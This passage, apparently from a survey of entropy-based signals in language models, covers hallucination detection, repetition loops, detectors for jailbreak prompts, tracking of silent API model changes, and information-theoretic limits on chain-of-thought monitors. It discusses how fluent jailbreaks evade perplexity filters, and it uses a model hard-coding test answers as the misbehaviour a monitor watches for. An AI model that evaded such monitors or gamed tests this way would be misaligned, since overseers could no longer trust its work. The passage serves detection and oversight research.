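| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in their length | 0.751 | 0.610 |
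| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Wrong answers tended to be longer, and semantic entropy correlated with length, at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. These results make it hard to claim that semantic entropy, which takes more computation, detects something length does not, especially for Mistral, where the AUROCs differed by only 0.02. They don't prove that semantic entropy merely measures length, since a hard question could make answers both longer and more varied.

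### Confident, repeated errors

Semantic entropy is zero whether all ten answers about Australia's capital mean Sydney or all ten mean Canberra. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address consistent errors like answering Sydney every time, which a model may have learned from common misconceptions in its training data. The term "confabulation" can obscure this limit because its meaning varies between papers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that recur however the question is phrased, and uses "semantic illusion" for errors that rephrasing corrects. A method that detects what Farquhar and colleagues called confabulations in 2024 could therefore miss most of the errors that the 2026 paper calls by that name.

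Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested error detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples. They call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. The table shows AUROCs for science questions. The "probe" is a small network trained to recognise errors from the model's internal vectors, and the two-model probe also uses the vectors of a second model that reads the answer.

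| Model | Semantic entropy, varying errors | Semantic entropy, repeated errors | Token probability, repeated errors | Probe, repeated errors | Two-model probe, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.633 | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.825 | 0.478 | 0.457 | 0.825 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.876 | 0.543 | 0.548 | 0.747 | 0.812 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.821 | 0.363 | 0.586 | 0.773 | 0.855 |

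Semantic entropy fails almost by definition. An error that never varies has a semantic entropy of zero, so a correct answer can at best tie with it, and a tie counts as half a success in the AUROC. If 80% of correct answers also have a semantic entropy of zero, the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. It can never exceed 0.5, so the value of 0.543 suggests that the detector used different samples from the ones that defined the errors.

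Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many errors that they repeated, or slightly more. If this trend continues, semantic entropy will catch a shrinking share of models' errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten answers were identical for about 12% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's hallucinations on general-knowledge questions. Counting answers that repeat the same error in different words would raise this share.

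A second model helps because different models often make different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. However, the probes need labelled examples for training, and they did worse on questions from a different collection.

Alignment training may make repeated answers more common because it reduces the variety of a model's output. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers from an aligned model to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that includes many common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. On a subset of 200 questions, the share was 28.5% for the aligned version of Qwen3-14B and 1% for its base version. The effect depends heavily on the model, since the share was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1% for an aligned Mistral model.

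The 40% figure is less certain than it looks because Liu grouped answers by spelling, counting two as the same if they shared at least 40% of their distinct pairs of neighbouring characters. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" share about 70%, so they would count as the same answer. Grouping by implication avoids this problem, but semantic entropy calculated that way had an AUROC of only about 0.51 on the 200 questions. Semantic entropy therefore seems to fail on this benchmark, whatever the exact share of repeated answers. The study is a preprint by one researcher and used small, compressed models.

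Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, also conclude that both token entropy and semantic entropy miss errors that a model makes confidently. They recommend measuring calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If answers with an average confidence of 0.92 are right 75% of the time, the gap is 0.17. Calibration error can show that a model is overconfident in general, but measuring it requires answers already marked right or wrong, and it doesn't show which new answer is false.

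### Cheaper measures

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as writing one, and comparing them adds to that. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method and reports that it needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another variant that takes less compute, semantic entropy probes, which predict semantic entropy from the model's internal vectors in a single run. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give a score of zero when the model makes the same error in every answer.

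Token entropy takes even less computation, because the model already calculates the necessary probabilities as it generates an answer. It can also vary between answers when semantic entropy is zero. On the TruthfulQA questions with only one group of answers, Liu reports an AUROC of 0.603 for token entropy, slightly better than chance, and 0.500 for methods that compare samples, which is equal to chance.

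Token entropy did better on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the maximum token entropy of an answer had an AUROC of 0.724. Qwen3-14B solved 84.4% of 500 problems, and accuracy was 93.2% among the half of its answers with the lowest entropy. But length alone had an AUROC of 0.849, and the half selected by length was 96.0% correct. Combining length with four entropy statistics gave an AUROC of 0.844, so entropy added nothing to length here.

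### Entropy Sentinel

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro developed Entropy Sentinel to estimate how well a model performs on a whole batch of questions, such as all the physics questions that users ask in a week. For each token in a response, it calculates entropy from the 20 most likely tokens. It then summarises the response in 17 features:

- the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the token entropies, five of their quantiles, and two measures of the shape of their distribution
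- accumulated entropy, which is the sum of the token entropies
- six features based on the tokens that appeared, including average, maximum and total surprisal

Some of these features, such as average surprisal and perplexity, are equivalent.

The main tests covered nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks, from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. A language model marked the answers, and its marks matched human judgment in 99% of 1,000 checks. The table shows how well five of the features separated wrong answers from right ones on MATH, a set of competition problems.

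| Feature | Phi-3.5-Mini | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated entropy | 0.818 | 0.933 | 0.601 | 0.886 | 0.914 |
| Mean entropy | 0.728 | 0.876 | 0.570 | 0.556 | 0.774 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.795 | 0.920 | 0.539 | 0.840 | 0.814 |
| 10% quantile of entropy | 0.825 | 0.861 | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.729 |
| Average surprisal | 0.698 | 0.875 | 0.569 | 0.540 | 0.413 |

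Accumulated entropy was often the strongest feature, but the 10% quantile did better for Phi-3.5-Mini and Qwen3-8B. Results also varied within a model family, as every feature in the table worked well for Qwen3-4B but much less well for Qwen3-8B.

The contrast is largest for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Accumulated entropy separated its correct answers from its wrong ones very well, while average surprisal ranked them slightly worse than chance. Total surprisal reached 0.907, so much of the gap comes from using totals instead of averages. For example, if a correct answer has 200 tokens averaging 0.5 bits and a wrong one has 1,000 tokens averaging 0.4 bits, the wrong answer has the higher total (400 bits compared with 100) but the lower average.

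This suggests that length explains much of the result, as it did in Liu's test. Responses could have at most 2,048 tokens, and one that reached this limit before its final answer would be both long and wrong. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared their features with length only on chat data, so it's unclear how much length explains on the science and maths benchmarks. It can't explain everything, though, because mean entropy, also an average, still reached 0.774 for GPT-OSS.

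### Why a batch is easier than one answer

Entropy Sentinel trains a classifier on answers already marked right or wrong. For each new answer x, the classifier uses the features to estimate the probability P(x) that the answer is correct. The estimated accuracy of a batch of n answers is the average:

A = (1/n) Σ P(x)

This average can be accurate even if the classifier's scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the classifier gives every answer in a batch of ten a 0.7 probability of being correct, and seven are correct. In another batch of ten, it gives every answer 0.4, and four are correct. The average equals the accuracy in both batches, although the AUROC within each is 0.5.

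Averaging also cancels random errors. If each answer independently has a 70% chance of being correct, the outcome of a single answer (0 or 1) varies around a prediction of 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points. For the average of 1,000 answers, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4 points. Consistent with this explanation, the AUROC for single answers explained less than 10% of the variation in the error of the batch estimates across models and benchmarks.

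Averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. If the model confidently repeats a misconception on many questions in a batch, its entropy is low, every P(x) is too high, and so is the average. The classifier's probabilities must therefore be right on average for new kinds of questions, which depends on the training data.

In one test, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained the classifier on one easy benchmark, GSM8K, and one very hard one, OlympiadBench, then estimated accuracy on the other eight. The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-Mini to 15 for GPT-OSS. For eight of the nine models, the estimates correlated with the true accuracies at 0.90 or higher. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. If the true accuracies are 40%, 60% and 80% and the estimates are 55%, 75% and 95%, the correlation is perfect but every estimate is 15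 points too high.

Training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty gave larger errors of 9 to 19 points. Across all the combinations tested, the choice of training benchmarks mattered more than the type of classifier or the number of features. The worst combinations contained only hard benchmarks, so the classifier saw few examples of success. The typical error also fell with more training benchmarks, from 20–27 points with one to 6–16 points with four.

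A simpler method often did as well or better. It sets a threshold on one feature and counts the share of answers on the correct side. With maximum entropy as the feature, its median error over all training combinations was 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier that used ten features. The two tied at 9 points when trained on GSM8K and OlympiadBench. The simple method needs answers that are either right or wrong, so it can't predict graded scores for open-ended conversation.

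### Estimates for chat conversations

For open-ended tasks, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used 1,300 turns from real user conversations in 11 categories. GPT-5.4-Mini rated each response from 1 to 10. They trained Entropy Sentinel on ten categories, used it to predict the average score of the eleventh, and repeated this for every category. The table compares these results with those from the benchmarks. All values are correlations, and the last column comes from a version that used only response length.

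| Model | Benchmarks (true accuracy) | Chat (judge's scores) | Chat, length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.54 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.97 | 0.38 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.98 | −0.22 | 0.11 |

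Four of the nine models tracked the judge closely, and the other five showed no statistically clear relationship. A high correlation on the benchmarks did not predict a high correlation on chat. The smaller Ministral model's correlation was 0.98 on the benchmarks and −0.22 on chat. With only 11 categories, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.98 for Phi-3.5-Mini and from −0.09 to 0.86 for GPT-OSS, so a moderate relationship for GPT-OSS is possible.

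In all four successful models, length alone did worse than the entropy features, although it reached 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B. This is good evidence that the chat results don't come from length alone, even though judges of this kind tend to reward longer responses. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also added length to the entropy features, which changed the correlations for these four models by at most 0.01. This second check is weaker because the full set of features already contains the number of tokens implicitly, as accumulated entropy divided by mean entropy.

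Different features worked on chat than on the benchmarks. For Phi-3.5-Mini, accumulated entropy had a correlation of only 0.14 with the judge's category scores, while mean entropy had 0.91. In all four successful models, categories with higher mean entropy got better scores, whereas on the benchmarks higher entropy usually meant a wrong answer. This may be because entropy partly reflects the type of task. A story can continue in more ways than a calculation, and a small model may also write stories better than it calculates. Entropy would then help identify the categories a model handles badly, but it would not measure the quality of any particular response.

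## Can entropy flag jailbreaks, repetition loops and other abnormal behaviour?

Abnormal behaviour can push entropy and surprisal up or down. A model that keeps repeating itself gives each repeated token a probability close to 1, while a garbled prompt contains tokens that no model could have predicted. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, are harder to detect with these measures when their wording is fluent. A change to the model itself may alter the probabilities of individual tokens without changing its entropy.

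### Why repetition loops sustain themselves

A model predicts each token from the preceding text, including its own output, so every copy of a sentence makes another copy more likely. The table below illustrates this for a ten-token sentence, with invented probabilities.

| Copy | Probability of each token | Surprisal of the whole copy | Chance of completing the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.8 | 3.2 bits | 11% |
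| Third | 0.95 | 0.74 bits | 60% |
| Fourth | 0.99 | 0.15 bits | 90% |
| Fifth | 0.999 | 0.014 bits | 99% |

With random sampling, the model will probably stop repeating the text before it finishes the second copy. If the program always picks the most likely token, a probability of 0.8 is enough to start an endless loop.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) observed this collapse in the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, whose entropy fell towards zero when a loop began. They attribute the persistence of loops to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. The model attended mainly to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones. Once the recent tokens were all repeats, they received even more attention, which made the next repeat more likely. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on observed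 attention weights, not on an experiment that changed them.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains how a loop can start. Suppose the correct next step has a probability of 0.7 in the training data and a restatement of an earlier fact has 0.3. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four other plausible ones, it learns to give each of the five a probability of 0.14, so the restatement becomes the most likely single option. At a temperature of 1, the model produces the restatement 30% of the time. At a temperature of 1/2, this rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 5 × 0.0196), or about 48%, and at a temperature of zero it is 100%.

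Their measurements fit this account. They sampled 20 answers to each problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME maths competitions at each of six temperatures. All the reasoning models they tested looped at low temperatures. At a temperature of zero, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose solutions it was trained on, looped in only 4%. The small model also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small model's answers remained much longer than QwQ-32B's. Pipis and colleagues conclude that randomness hides the faulty probabilities without correcting them.

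### How often models loop

Duan and colleagues built a benchmark of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as calculating a square root to many decimal places or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained each kind.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
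|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 | 62.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.7 | 8.7 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8 | 0.6 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, while statement loops occurred mostly in open reasoning models. These rates come from problems chosen to provoke loops. On AIME 2025, no model looped in more than 10% of its answers, and most of the commercial models did not loop at all. The commercial models ran with their providers' default settings, so the comparison with open models is approximate. Newer models have since replaced both commercial models in the table.

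Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, whereas Duan and colleagues report no significant relationship between size and looping. In Duan and colleagues' figures, looping declines with size in R1-Distill-Qwen (62%, 56% and 50% with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) but not in Qwen3 (29%, 27% and 31% with 8, 14 and 32 billion).

### Catching loops

The simplest detector doesn't use probabilities. Pipis and colleagues count an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 units of text appears in it at least 20 times. If the units are tokens, a repeated ten-token sentence meets this threshold after 19 × 10 + 30 = 220 tokens, and a repeated 100-token paragraph meets it after 1,930.

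An entropy alarm could react sooner, but the study of forking tokens found that many tokens in normal reasoning also have an entropy close to zero. A useful alarm would therefore go off only after a long, unbroken run of low entropy. Even then, a model correctly copying a quotation or a block of code could trigger it.

Predicting a loop before it starts is harder. Duan and colleagues found that before a statement loop, models often go over the same ideas in different words, with many high-entropy tokens such as "But" and "Wait". Low entropy is thus a sign that a loop has already begun. For an early warning, they instead used a classifier that gives each sentence a score x, based on the model's internal vectors, for how much it resembles looping text. A running total then accumulates scores above a reference value r:

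Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Suppose r is 0.3 and six sentences score 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The totals are 0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.0. If the alarm requires a total above 0.8 for three sentences in a row, the second sentence's high score does not trigger it by itself, and the alarm goes off at the sixth sentence.

In tests on eight models, this method predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition began. It also raised an alarm in 24% to 34% of the answers that never looped, a false-positive rate that Duan and colleagues call low. A program that stopped the model at each alarm would interrupt those answers too. Without the rule that the total must stay high for several sentences, the method predicted 72% to 86% of loops, but the false-positive rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

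### Perplexity filters for garbled prompts

Some jailbreaks contain strings of apparently random tokens that a computer search has found to weaken a model's safety training. These strings have very high surprisal, so a filter can use a language model to measure each prompt's perplexity and reject prompts that score high. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) note in *What Intermediate Layers Know* that this approach needs no training but can flag many harmless prompts. They trace it to two 2023 papers, one by Alon and Kamfonas and one by Jain and colleagues.

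Suppose a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens that average 4 bits and 20 garbled ones that average 14 bits. The whole prompt averages 9 bits, which gives a perplexity of 512, compared with 16 for the ordinary part alone. In a prompt with 380 ordinary tokens, the same garbled string raises the average only to 4.5 bits and the perplexity to about 23. A filter that scores short stretches separately would still detect the string, but it would also flag harmless text that is hard to predict, such as a serial number or an error log.

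Perplexity depends on how predictable a prompt's wording is, not on what it asks for. A harmful request in plain English can be as predictable as a harmless one, so it passes a perplexity filter. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) therefore consider these filters ineffective against fluently written attacks, including those in languages other than English. Researchers have instead looked for signs of these attacks in the model's response and internal computations.

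### SENTRY: surprisal in the first ten tokens

Rubenbauer and colleagues developed SENTRY, which examines the first ten tokens of the model's answer. They reason that safety training makes refusals predictable, and that answers to ordinary requests also have predictable openings. A successful jailbreak puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, so the harmful answer should have higher surprisal.

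Although the "SE" in SENTRY stands for "semantic entropy", the method doesn't sample several answers and group them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It calculates a weighted average of the surprisals in one answer:

score = Σ s(xᵢ) Rᵢ / Σ Rᵢ

Rᵢ is the relevance of token i, measured by how much the meaning of the sentence changes when the token is removed. For example, if a three-token answer has surprisals of 1, 3 and 2 bits and relevances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.1 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.5 bits, compared with a plain average of 2 bits.

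The main test used 50 harmless prompts, 50 openly harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks for each model. Each score in this table is the average, in nats, of the middle half of a group.

| Model | Harmless | Openly harmful | Jailbreak | Jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
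| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

SENTRY gave jailbreaks clearly higher scores in the Llama and Mistral models. Llama 2's score for openly harmful prompts was close to zero because the model nearly always begins its refusals the same way. SENTRY failed for Vicuna, which has little safety training and also answered most of the openly harmful prompts. Falcon3 refused every jailbreak, so its results don't show whether SENTRY would detect a successful one.

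SENTRY raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 75th percentile for harmless prompts, so about a quarter of harmless prompts trigger it by design. For Llama 3 8B, Rubenbauer and colleagues report that SENTRY caught all 50 jailbreaks with a precision of 72%, meaning that 72% of its alarms were correct. This implies about 19 false alarms among the other 100 prompts. Some of these were openly harmful requests that the model had refused.

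A larger test with 200 prompts of each kind gave similar results. SENTRY detected jailbreaks with an F1 score between 0.77 and 0.82 for the Llama and Mistral models. Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise harmful content, scored between 0.05 and 0.54. But both received only ten tokens of each answer, and harmful content may not appear that early. The comparison shows that SENTRY can work with very little text, but it doesn't show whether SENTRY is better than Llama Guard on complete answers.

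The jailbreaks were also quite uniform, because Rubenbauer and colleagues used the same set of prompt changes for most models, including random words and requests to adopt a persona. These changes could make the start of an answer less predictable even if the request were harmless. Adding them to harmless prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the odd format.

### Entropy trends in intermediate layers

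Nikolenko and colleagues tried to recognise harmful prompts before the model writes anything. They used the logit lens, the technique behind Entropy-Lens, to calculate the next-token entropy at each position of the prompt in eight layers. They then measured whether entropy tends to rise or fall across the prompt.

One measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps on which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. This direction was down for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and up for Gemma-7b. Another measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs of positions in which the later entropy is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3 bits and the typical direction is down, two of the three steps go down, so the monotonicity is 2/3. The later entropy is higher in one of the six pairs and lower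 in five, so τ is (1 − 5)/6 ≈ −0.67.

The researchers combined three collections of harmful prompts with two of ordinary harmless ones. They then repeated the test with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in style. The table shows the average AUROC at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

| Measure | Harmless prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
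|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Ordinary | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ | Ordinary | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Monotonicity | Similar to harmful ones | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |
| Kendall's τ | Similar to harmful ones | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.320 |

With ordinary prompts for comparison, the trend was a more consistent signal across models than mean entropy. On one pair of collections, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.889 for Qwen3 but 0.617 for Gemma. The trend was also clearer in the middle layers than in the final layer, where Kendall's τ for Gemma fell from 0.796 to 0.458.

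With similar harmless prompts, every average AUROC fell below 0.5. The worst case was an AUROC of 0.090, for Llama's monotonicity with StrongREJECT, one of the harmful collections. This means the harmless prompt looked more suspicious in 91% of pairs. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the measure responds to how a prompt is built, not to whether it is harmful. The use of base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b, supports this because the trend can't depend on training to refuse harmful requests.

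They argue that most real users write ordinary prompts, so the poor result doesn't imply many false alarms in practice, but they report no false-positive rates. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.941 would mean catching about 71% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%, and about 45% at 1%. Harmless questions about medicines, crime or security could cause many more false alarms because they resemble harmful prompts. The study also didn't check whether any prompt led to a harmful answer.

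### Six signals on the same responses

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, compared six signals on the same responses, with the same limit on false alarms. They gave 650 jailbreak prompts and 550 harmless ones to each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which produced 3,600 responses of up to 32 tokens. The jailbreaks came from seven families of attacks. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and OKTest, which test whether models refuse too often, so many of these prompts mention sensitive subjects.

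Two of the signals use the next-token distribution: its entropy, and 1 minus the highest token probability. The others use attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens:

H = −(1/log K) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

K is the number of earlier tokens, and the attention weights pᵢ add up to 1. Dividing by log K puts the result between 0 and 1. For weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, attention entropy is 1.75/2 = 0.875. Attention entropy differs from token entropy, because a model can spread its attention widely and still give one next token nearly all the probability.

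Three signals track how attention entropy changes relative to its level in the prompt. The first is the absolute size of the change. The second compares the change with its recent average, and the third adds up changes over time, giving more weight to recent ones.

For each signal, Dang and colleagues set a threshold that would flag at most 5% of harmless responses in the training data, then tested it on other prompts. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts flagged by each step. Step 1 comes before the model writes its first token.

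| Signal | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated change in attention entropy | 41.8 | 64.9 | 77.3 |
| Attention entropy | 36.0 | 45.5 | 75.1 |
| Change compared with its recent average | 0.0 | 39.9 | 43.6 |
| Next-token entropy | 4.9 | 8.2 | 16.0 |
| 1 minus the highest token probability | 2.7 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| Absolute change in attention entropy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

On the test prompts, the false-positive rate was 4.4% for the accumulated signal and 5.1% for attention entropy. Both signals caught about three quarters of the jailbreaks by step 32, so the main benefit of adding up the changes was earlier detection.

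Next-token entropy caught only 16% of jailbreak prompts, but differences between the evaluations may explain the apparent conflict with SENTRY's results. SENTRY wrongly flags about a quarter of harmless prompts, while Dang and colleagues aimed for 5%. SENTRY's evaluation also focused on jailbreaks that the model answered, whereas Dang and colleagues included those it refused. Refusals usually have low surprisal, so a detector that flags high entropy will miss them.

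The labels in this comparison show where each prompt came from, not whether the response was harmful. An alarm at step 1 can only reflect the prompt, so these signals may partly depend on the typical format of an attack family. The test data contained no prompts or requests identical to those in the training data, but all seven families could appear in both. The results therefore don't show how well the signals would detect a new kind of attack.

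The accumulated signal caught almost no jailbreaks when it always treated a rise in attention entropy as suspicious. The 77.3% comes from a version whose direction Dang and colleagues matched to the data. TERM itself is a defence that uses a rise in attention entropy to decide how strongly to alter the model's internal processing. It increased the share of jailbreaks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted from 38% to 97%. But nearly the same signal fails as a detector, so the defence's success doesn't show that its signal can detect jailbreaks.

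The results for attention entropy also depend on the choice of harmless prompts, as the entropy trends did. In another test across ten models, attention entropy separated harmful prompts from school maths problems almost perfectly in many layers. When the harmless prompts were general instructions instead, the AUROC was close to 0.5 (chance level) in many layers and below 0.5 in some. The near-perfect separation from maths problems may reflect little more than the difference in subject.

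### Detecting a changed model

Companies sometimes change a model without telling API users. They may train it further, compress it to save money or run it on different hardware. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) detects such changes by repeatedly sending the prompt "x" and requesting one token of output with its log-probabilities.

These values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because the computer processes each request together with other users' requests. The method therefore averages the log-probability of each token over several requests. It then compares two periods by the average absolute difference over n tokens:

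S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁(x) − ā₂(x)|

The two toy models from the first section show why this is better than comparing entropies. The first model gives A, B, C and D log-probabilities of −1, −2, −3 and −3 bits, and the second gives them −2, −3, −3 and −1 bits. Both have an entropy of 1.75 bits, so an entropy monitor would miss a swap from one model to the other. The log-probabilities differ by 1, 1, 0 and 2 bits, so S is 1 bit.

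To judge whether S could be due to chance, the program mixes the responses from both periods, splits them at random many times and recalculates S for each split. If 10 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least as high as the original S, the p-value is 0.01.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. The alterations included further training, random noise and the removal of some weights. They compared the method with two other tests, one based on algebra questions and one based on the text of longer responses.

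| Method | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparison of response texts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The log-probability method could detect a single step of ordinary further training. Its overall advantage over the algebra test is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, but the log-probability method is more than 2,000 times cheaper. All three methods were worse at detecting LoRA, a form of training that changes the weights much less.

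The researchers then monitored 189 models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these changes were real, so the false-positive rate is unknown. Of the four providers the researchers contacted about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one said it makes changes regularly.

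Only 23% of the models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. A company could evade the test by recognising the monitoring prompt and returning the old response. The method can't distinguish new hardware from a new model, or an improvement from a malicious change. In one case, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. The researchers therefore recommend the method as a cheap first check that can prompt a closer investigation.

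## How much does a chain of thought tell a monitor about the answer?

Some developers use a second language model, called a monitor, to read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The information density of the reasoning doesn't show whether the monitor will catch misbehaviour. Random letters have high surprisal, for example, but they don't help a reader predict the answer if the model ignores them when it answers. A short, predictable sentence such as "I'll just hard-code the expected results" is far more useful to the monitor.

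Mutual information measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces a monitor's uncertainty about the behaviour it watches for. The information peaks described earlier related single tokens to the correct answer, whereas a monitor can use the whole chain of thought and needs information about what the model will actually do.

### The limit on what a monitor can gain

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring with four variables:

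- X is the prompt.
- Z is the chain of thought, which depends on X.
- O is the output, which depends on X and Z.
- Y is the attribute to detect, such as whether a program hard-codes the answers to its tests.

Y must depend only on the output and the prompt, so the framework may not apply to properties of the model itself, such as whether it can tell a test from real use.

An ideal monitor would know the exact probability of each output after any prompt and reasoning. Anwar and colleagues compare its accuracy with that of an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. The difference, δ, has a limit:

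0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The mutual information is measured in nats. If it is 0.02, the limit is √0.04 = 0.2, so reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

The proof starts with how much the reasoning changes the probability of each value of Y. Accuracy can't rise by more than the sum of these changes. Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum in terms of the information gained, and averaging over prompts and reasoning gives the formula.

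Suppose a model hard-codes half of its programs, so a guess from the prompt alone is right 50% of the time. Its reasoning comes in two equally common kinds, and it hard-codes after the first kind 60% of the time and after the second 40% of the time. A monitor that reads the reasoning is right 60% of the time, a gain of 10 points. Reading the reasoning lowers the entropy of Y, whether the model hard-codes, from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, so the mutual information is 0.02 nats.

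The gain is only half of what the formula allows, and the formula could be tightened by a factor of two. Probabilities add up to 1, so an increase for one value of Y requires an equal total decrease across the other values. The probability of the best guess can therefore rise by at most half the sum of the absolute changes.

A monitor needs much more information to reach high accuracy. For an attribute with two equally likely values, Anwar and colleagues calculate that the monitor needs at least 0.12 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

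Accuracy is a poor measure for rare behaviour. Suppose a model hard-codes 10% of its programs, and its reasoning shows whether the chance that a given program is hard-coded is 20% or zero. The reasoning provides about 0.07 nats of information, but "no hard-coding" remains the best guess in both cases, so accuracy stays at 90%. The information would still help someone decide which programs to inspect.

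### Information about the wrong thing

Reasoning can help a monitor predict the output without revealing the attribute. Anwar and colleagues separate the two kinds of information:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

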